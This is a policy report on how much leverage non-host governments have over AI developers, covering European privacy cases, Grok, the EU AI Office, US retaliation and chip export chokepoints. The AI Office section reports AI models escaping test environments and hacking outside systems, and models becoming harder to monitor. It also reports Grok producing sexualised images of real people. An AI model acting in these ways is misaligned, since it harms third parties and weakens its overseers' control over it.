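OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and started negotiating. The Garante published a list of conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th with a fuller privacy notice, an age question for Italian users, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Three days earlier, OpenAI had added a setting that let users everywhere keep their new chats out of training. Italy may have prompted this change, but OpenAI did not attribute it to the order and may have already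 planned it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI retrained a model.

OpenAI probably gave in so quickly because it wanted to keep the whole European market. Two weeks after the order, Europe's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy alone brought in little revenue. OpenAI later said that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of roughly €750,000.

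People in Italy could not access ChatGPT for four weeks unless they used a VPN to appear to be in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The disruption would be much greater today because far more businesses depend on these models.

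The fine came much later and had much less effect. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for a lack of transparency, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered the company to run a media campaign about how it trains its models. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment also cancelled the order to run the media campaign, according to WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

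The court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, but did not find that the company had obeyed the law. PPC Land reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Ireland in early 2024, and the GDPR normally gives the lead in such cases to the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment. A local office gives a government something to seize, but in the EU a company may also be able to choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters.

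### DeepSeek's two Italian cases

In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they trained on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, again under the GDPR.

DeepSeek's app had become unavailable in Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but people who already had the app or used the website could often still access the service. Italian companies could also download the model's weights and run it on their own machines, which sent no data to China. The order did little harm to Italy because ChatGPT and Gemini were available, but it also gave the Garante no control over how DeepSeek handled data in Hangzhou.

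Italy's competition authority had more success with a smaller demand. In June 2025 it opened a consumer protection case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings, even though DeepSeek had earlier told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it was outside Italian jurisdiction. The simplest explanation is that improving a warning took little work, whereas the Garante was questioning how the company stored and used data.

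### Uncollected fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people by their faces. Its case is a good test of what a fine can do to a company with no office in Europe, though Clearview is not a frontier developer. Several European regulators told it to stop collecting photographs of their countries' residents and to delete the ones it had.

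| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public record that Clearview has paid any of it. The company argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The European regulators considered their legal claim valid because the GDPR covers companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, but they had no bank account to freeze or sales to block.

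In Britain, a tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in 2023 on the ground that the company served only foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. After more than three years, the British regulator had established its authority to make the rule but had not shown that it could collect the fine.

The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. These steps could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, which would be harder for them to avoid than a fine.

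Clearview did change its business to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric data law. In 2022 it agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The Illinois law was no stricter than the GDPR in most respects, but an Illinois judge could enforce a judgment against an American company.

### Grok's sexual images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built into it, to undress women and children in photographs. Governments used laws they already had to press the company to stop this. Indonesia and Malaysia ordered internet providers to block Grok on 10 and 11 January. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Help Net Security reports that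 the European Commission told X to preserve its documents about Grok and later that month opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing for all users worldwide, and would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Both changes appear to have been filters around the model. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced such images at times.

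Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised further safeguards. Both countries have modest markets, but they can claim credit for the local commitments with some confidence. They can claim only part of the credit for the worldwide filter, because California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of that change, and the company also faced a possible British fine and angry advertisers.

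The blocks caused little disruption in Indonesia and Malaysia because residents could still use X and other chatbots. Britain had more to lose from banning X, since Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, threatened a bill to impose sanctions on the country if it did. The EU responded with an investigation and with a ban, in the AI Omnibus, on systems that make such images.

### The AI Office's first four months

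The AI Office depended on companies' goodwill until 2 August 2026. In May, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model with strong cyber abilities, but the Commission's talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not reached that stage, according to KFGO, an American radio station. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The privacy association IAPP reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

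The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Most of the questions were about copyright. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv) reports that many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none.

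Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect the weights from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request gets a second one before it risks a fine.

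In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it saw the change firsthand, but it also earns money from companies that worry about enforcement.

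The Office soon had several accidents to ask about more specifically. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google reported a similar incident with Gemini in September. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

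In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November, it had requested more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had since changed its safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

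At the start of December, the Commission said that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. It may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Office has not announced any model evaluations under its new powers, corrective orders or fines.

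No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have presumably tightened their test environments, but any company would do that after its software hacked a third party, even without a letter from the EU. The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups have urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify developers' statements about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

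### Whether the EU can act on accidents in testing

The incidents happened during tests inside the companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The Commission says the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this. He explains to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market. It also exempts research.

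According to Bloomberg's sources, officials may be able to get round the exemption by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If courts accepted this argument, the Commission could fine a developer for what it does with a model it has never sold, and calculate the fine on the turnover from all the models it does sell. The EU would then have some influence over how developers use models internally, because it controls its own market.

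A recall would help much less. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify the precautions companies must take, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

OpenAI has already broken one of the Act's clearer rules, which required it to report an accident in May when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission admitted in September that OpenAI had not filed the report. OpenAI has faced no penalty so far.

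### Late launches and withheld products

Companies have often launched AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google offered its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information. Meta postponed its assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. It began training on the posts in May 2025, nearly a year after the regulator's request, and let people opt out through a form.

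X had started to train Grok on its users' public posts, and in August 2024 the Irish regulator took it to court. X agreed to stop using posts that Europeans had written between early May and 1 August 2024, and made the commitment permanent in September. This is the clearest case in this section of a government changing what went into a model when its country had no frontier developer. Ireland could do this because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The change probably made no difference to what Grok could do, because a few months of posts make up a tiny part of a training set.

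Meta has also withheld products from Europe. In 2024 it released Llama models that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. These companies could not legally use the models, although the weights were still available on the internet. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A late launch is weak evidence that regulation caused the delay, though. Advertisements in ChatGPT reached 31 European countries in August 2026 after six months of tests in the United States, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026), which gives no legal reason for the gap. Companies often test a product at home first, and leading models often reach Europe on time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day in August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties began to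 apply to new models.

There is even less evidence of a Brussels effect in AI. Anyone can read the training-data summaries that companies publish for the EU and the frameworks they publish for California. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have changed how it trains or tests its models worldwide because EU law required it, though the code's signatories may have done so without saying why.

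### American retaliation

The US government has repeatedly threatened to punish countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. That December the US trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, including the French AI developer Mistral. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price, as Soares reports.

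The United States has also punished individuals. On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X €120 million, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship of Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Officials now have a personal reason to hesitate before signing an order against an American developer.

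Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax under pressure from the United States. The tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. The parliamentary budget officer had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August and broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

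Canada's retreat on the tax shows that a country can have much more to lose in such a dispute than the companies do. The companies only had to wait while the US government threatened a country that sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States. Canada wouldn't necessarily abandon a safety rule in the same way, since a tax only moves money and voters might defend a safety rule more strongly.

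The EU has yielded less to American pressure. It has continued to fine American companies and kept the August 2026 date for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Critics blamed American pressure when it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, but European companies had also lobbied for that delay.

### Brazil's suspension of X

A government can block a foreign company's service if the company defies its orders, as Brazil did with X in 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to block accounts accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and in August it closed its Brazilian office after Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires companies like X to have a representative in the country. On 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone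 who used a VPN to get round the block.

After X closed its Brazilian office, Elon Musk still had property that Moraes could seize. Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk also controls, and moved about 18 million reais from Starlink and X to the treasury. X lost more than 20 million users, many of whom went to a competitor, Bluesky. Within weeks, X blocked the user accounts as ordered, named a representative and agreed to pay fines totalling 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). The service returned on 8 October.

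This is one of the best documented cases of direct leverage by a country without a frontier developer, because X refused to comply until Brazil had punished it. But X could comply by hiding some accounts in Brazil, with almost no effect on its business elsewhere. Obeying an order to retrain a model would cost far more. A developer might also have no sister company with money in Brazilian banks.

A year later, in July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He gave the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro as the main reason but also cited court orders against American social media companies. The US government cancelled Moraes's visa and imposed financial sanctions on him. It exempted many goods from the tariff from the start, removed the tariff on coffee, beef and other foods in November, and lifted the sanctions in December. The retaliation hurt Brazil, but its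 courts did not withdraw the orders, and they convicted Bolsonaro.

### Australia's conditions for AI companies

Australia may try something similar with AI. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, an opinion piece of November 2026, argues that wealthy countries can set conditions for AI companies operating within their borders because the companies are counting on those markets for future growth. At the time, Foreign Minister Penny Wong was about to make AI a main concern of Australian foreign policy. Australia does not yet have a law that sets such conditions on frontier developers.

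Australia's precedent is its minimum age for social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies had opposed the law, but they closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. The government took some political risk, but there was no serious loss of service because adults kept their accounts.

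In an older and less one-sided case, Facebook removed all news from its Australian service for about a week in 2021, when the government was preparing a bill to make platforms pay for news. It also removed some pages of health departments and charities. Facebook restored the news after the government amended the bill. Its owner, Meta, then signed deals with publishers, but declined to renew them three years later.

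These precedents support rules about who may use an AI service and what it shows them. Australia already has some rules of this kind. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. But the precedents provide little evidence about whether Australia could make a developer test a model differently before release. The Lowy Institute concedes that a company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to ignore a bloc's, and cites a joint statement by Japan and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN as an example. That statement is about keeping a choice of technology providers, which is very different from a common demand on developers.

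The American government may also limit how many data centres are built in other countries. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad. If the tax led those companies to build at home instead, other governments would have fewer servers they could inspect or shut down, though they could still set conditions on access to their markets.

### Which demands changed something

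| Government and demand | What changed | Level of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2024: stop training Grok on Europeans' posts | X left out about three months of posts | Model, through its training data |
| Several governments, 2026: stop Grok from undressing people | Filters, partly worldwide and partly where such images are illegal | Service, local and worldwide |
| Italy, 2023: give ChatGPT users information and choices | Privacy notice, age question, objection form | Local service, with some changes across Europe |
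| Italy, 2025: stop DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | Apps left the Italian stores | Local service, in part |
| Italy, 2025–26: warn DeepSeek's users about false answers | Clearer warnings | Local service |
| Brazil, 2024: block accounts on X | Blocked accounts, a representative, paid fines | Local service |
| Australia, 2025: keep under-16s off social media | About 4.7 million closed accounts | Local service |
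| Italy, 2024: €15 million fine on OpenAI | A court annulled it | Nothing |
| Several European regulators, 2022–24: delete Clearview's photographs | No known payment or deletion | Nothing |
| EU AI Office, 2026: explain safety practices | Answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, under assessment | Nothing known yet |

The successful demands were easy to meet in one country, and most came with a threat to cut off users within days. Fines alone worked poorly. Two changed nothing, one because OpenAI won in court and the other because Clearview had nothing in Europe to lose.

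The only change to a model's training came from a privacy law and concerned whose data was used. None of these governments has publicly made a developer remove a dangerous ability from a model, run a particular safety test or postpone a release worldwide. This is partly because few have tried. Until August 2026, no government outside the host countries had both a law that clearly required such things of frontier developers and penalties large enough to matter.

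### Cases that never become public

These cases are not a fair sample of what governments ask for and get. Journalists write about bans and record fines, but seldom about a company that fixes a problem after a regulator politely asks about it. Companies have little reason to publicize product changes they made for one regulator, since others might ask for the same. The public record could therefore make governments look weaker than they are.

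There are some signs that AI companies have quietly complied with EU rules. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" for a year before it could punish anyone, and the European Commission says these were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. Some companies did not receive the August requests because they were already talking to the Office. They may have changed their tests after those talks, or they may only have answered the Office's questions well.

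Secrecy can also hide failures. The public learned only months after the RubyGems accident that OpenAI had not reported it, and other companies may have failed to report incidents that nobody has discovered. The record also leaves out proposals that governments quietly dropped. These omissions make governments look stronger than they are, and there is no way to tell from published cases which bias is larger.

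The Commission's November questions could help, because it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed since the incidents. If the Commission published the answers with the date of each change, outsiders could at least see which changes came before its first request and which came after.

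## Whether control of chipmaking gives supplier countries a say over AI developers

Frontier developers depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, equipment and materials from Japan, memory from South Korea and processors from Taiwan. No supplier government is publicly known to have used this dependence to win a safety or regulatory concession from an AI developer. Governments have used control of such critical supplies against one another, mostly in disputes over trade and military technology. The United States has had the advantage in most of these disputes, partly because its export law covers many goods made in other countries.

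### How a foreign chip falls under American law

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a British company designs a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to a Malaysian data-centre company. The chip never enters the United States, but the sale needs an American licence if it meets four conditions:

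1. The chip is a "direct product" of American technology. Either specified American technology or software produced it directly, or it came from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists the inputs that count under each version of the rule. Advanced chip factories all use American equipment, so TSMC's chips qualify.
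2. The rule covers this type of product. It covers AI chips above a set level of performance.
3. The rule covers the destination. Some versions apply only to certain countries or named buyers, but the one for advanced AI chips applies worldwide. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
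4. The sale requires a licence. A product can fall under American export law without needing one, as *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended* explains, because that depends on the product, the destination and the user. A Malaysian buyer has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. A German buyer usually doesn't.

If TSMC shipped the chip without a licence, it would risk fines, prosecution and losing its American equipment. A separate test is based on the American parts in a foreign product. It normally applies only when those parts exceed a certain share of the product's value, but BIS has set that share at zero for some lithography machines, so a single controlled American part is enough to trigger it.

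These rules let the US government block a sale but not order one. If Taiwan stopped shipping AI chips to American companies, no licensing rule would make TSMC deliver them. But TSMC could not sell the same chips to China instead, so Taiwan would lose the income from those sales.

### Present rules on who may buy AI chips

| Buyer | American rule |
|---|---|
| Customer in China, chips up to about the H200's level | Case-by-case review |
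| Customer in China, more powerful chips | BIS normally refuses |
| Company in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the company or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Company in a close ally such as Japan or Norway | Usually no licence |
| Data centre anywhere that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed |

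The threshold in the last row equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, chose the five countries in the third row because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

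The case-by-case policy for China dates from January 2026. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires an American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. Nvidia also had to route H200s through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

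US officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). But Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### Dutch licensing of ASML's machines

If any small country can use a chokepoint to gain influence, the Netherlands should be able to. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and only one competitor, Japan's Nikon, in immersion DUV machines, the best of the older type. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over sales of the older machines to China.

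The Netherlands began restricting EUV exports in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking equipment to China and urged its allies to do the same. The US and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and that June the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for ASML's most advanced DUV machines. It then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

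In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to older ASML machines containing any American parts. The Dutch government revoked some of its export licences in January 2024, after American complaints. In September 2024 it adopted the American restriction on the older machines, and the United States stopped applying its own version. The Dutch government regained the power to license these exports by agreeing to largely follow American policy.

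One former American official told Dylan that the Netherlands acted because the United States "was forcing them to". None of the American interviewees cited Dutch retaliation as a reason for not applying the direct product rule sooner. They had held back mainly to protect the alliance and partly because foreign companies might replace American parts to escape the rule.

A Dutch threat to withhold machines would also have been hard to believe, because ASML depends on the United States. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government withheld machines, the US government could therefore respond by stopping ASML's production.

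Former officials may not want to admit that they feared a small ally, and the Dutch delay earned ASML about a year of extra sales. But the Netherlands was only trying to protect its own company's business with China, and it would need much more influence to make an American developer change a model.

The pressure has since increased with the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

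The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China by telling parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). So far the government has lobbied in Washington and coordinated with the EU, and it is preparing for the bill to pass, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill in December.

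### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan introduced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, also after American pressure. When the United States wrote new direct product rules for equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption.

The same package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore need American permission to sell this memory to China, even when they make it in South Korea. Similarly, Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, in 2020 after the Commerce Department extended the direct product rule to chips made for Huawei.

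These governments have occasionally used chip inputs for their own purposes. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed local ones, and production continued. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after South Korea proposed to compensate the victims through its own foundation.

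In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was pressing it to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the plan within days, after South Africa asked for talks. Trying this on the United States, which supplies most of Taiwan's weapons, would be far riskier.

### Nexperia and Chinese rare earths

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power over the company's major decisions. He feared that the chief executive was moving Nexperia's technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended the executive in early October. According to court documents, American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably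 need a new chief executive to avoid US trade restrictions on Wingtech.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. China started granting exemptions in November, after a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, and Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. Although the Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's headquarters, China controlled a later stage of production that customers couldn't quickly replace.

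China has had more success with rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal to restore magnet supplies. That month it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which Lutnick linked to the magnet deal.

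In October 2025 China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year, and the United States agreed to do the same for a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

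This is the best evidence that a supplier can change American policy on AI chips. But China could withstand tariffs and lost imports long enough to bargain, which the Netherlands probably couldn't. China also wanted more technology for its companies and didn't ask for safer models.

### What a six-month halt would cost

Installed chips keep working, so a halt in deliveries would only stop developers from adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows by about 26% a quarter. If the latest quarter's sales were 100 units, sales had always grown at this rate, and every chip were still in use, the installed total would be about 485 units. The next two quarters would add 126 and 159 units.

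| Installed computing power | No halt | Six-month halt, then sales at the planned level | Six-month halt, then all growth runs six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 485 | 485 | 485 |
| After 6 months | 770 | 485 | 485 |
| After 18 months | 1,940 | 1,655 | 1,222 |

By the end of the halt, the world would have 37% less computing power than without it. A year later the gap would be 15% if factories delivered what they had planned for that year, or still 37% if the halt had also delayed their expansion. Sales grew even faster before 2024, so the older stock is probably smaller than 485 and the initial gap somewhat larger than 37%.

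Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a quarter and could sell more if it had more servers. If its revenue grew in line with world computing power, then over the six months it would earn $28.5 billion without a halt and $20 billion with one. The difference of $8.5 billion probably overestimates the loss, because the developer could raise prices, make its software more efficient and save the money it would have spent on new chips. It could also train its next model on time by taking servers from customers, so the halt might not delay the model that worried the supplier.

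Taiwan is the country best placed to cause such a halt. TSMC had revenue of about $122 billion in 2025 and said a percentage in the high teens came from AI processors. Six months without these sales would cost it about $11 billion at 2025 volumes and considerably more at 2026 volumes. One large developer could lose almost as much, and all the developers and cloud companies together would lose several times more.

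The Netherlands would have to wait much longer for results. ASML had sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Quell. Halting all sales for six months would cost it about €23 billion in revenue, though it might recover some of this later from customers who still wanted the machines. Withdrawing ASML's service engineers would hurt chipmakers sooner than withholding new machines, because installed machines need constant expert maintenance.

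Even an unlikely halt could justify a cheap concession. If the developer saw a 1% chance of losing $8.5 billion, its expected loss would be $85 million, which is more than the $50 million cost of the safety tests. But the developer could instead ask the US government to threaten the supplier, which might cost the developer almost nothing. A halt would also hit every developer that buys the chips, including those that had already run the tests, so each would have less reason to comply on its own.

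### Leverage from hosting data centres

A country that hosts a data centre can cut its power, tax it or send in inspectors, but these powers give the host little control over a developer with many other data centres. At the growth rate above, a developer that could get the chips would replace a loss of 1% of its computing power in about four days and a loss of 5% in about three weeks. The host would have more influence if a large training run depended on that one site, but the developer could usually resume the run from a saved copy elsewhere.

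A country can raise money by taxing the data centres it hosts, but if the taxes are heavy, it will get fewer new ones. Economists have long noted that a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens once it has built something it can't move, such as a mine. A data centre's buildings and power lines can't be moved either, but its chips lose value within a few years, and the operator can put the next generation in another country.

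Inspection is probably more useful for safety. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, has proposed that cloud companies screen both their customers and the kind of computing those customers do, according to an opinion piece from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. A country that hosts data centres could require this by law in all of them. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Because of the new American rule, many operators there already have to find out whether Chinese companies are behind their customers, so giving Malaysian officials the same information would take little extra work.

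American licence terms limit what host countries can do with the hardware. An American cloud company can now import advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian one has to apply. The easiest way for Malaysia to get chips is therefore to let American companies own them, which also gives the US government authority over the owner. If Malaysia seized the chips, transferring them to a local company would require an American licence too. Malaysia could keep the chips running for a while without one, but it would risk losing technical support and future deliveries.

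Host countries may have more influence before construction starts. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy supplies to negotiate a change in American export policy. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, considered this the only serious feat of AI diplomacy by a middle power up to then. But the Emirates were bargaining for chips, and a country that adds safety demands may lose the project to one that doesn't.

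### Having a chokepoint and using it

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every technological future, especially those where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House, a British think tank, also sees specialising in one part of the supply chain as a route to influence, and gives ASML as its example.

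In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht writes that supplier countries have "real leverage" over AI development but that using it "would be economically suicidal". He expects them to try it only if AI has damaged their economies so badly that they see no other choice. A government that desperate would probably want to stop AI development altogether and would have little interest in better tests.

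The two views are compatible, because the Carnegie researchers mainly want middle powers to keep their access to American models. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht also recommended using bottlenecks to bargain for chips and models. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026), the Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn goes further: he wants Europe to withhold ASML machines from the United States until Europe gets access to the most advanced models.

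A supplier country can more easily threaten to halt chipmaking supplies to keep its access to AI models than do so to change how a developer tests them. If the United States had already cut the Netherlands off from the best models, the Dutch government would have less to lose by retaliating, and voters would probably support it. If the Netherlands demanded stricter testing of models for biological weapons risks, it would be starting the dispute and would risk its access to models, its exports and its American security guarantee. Henry Farrell, who helped develop the theory of chokepoints, warns in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure.

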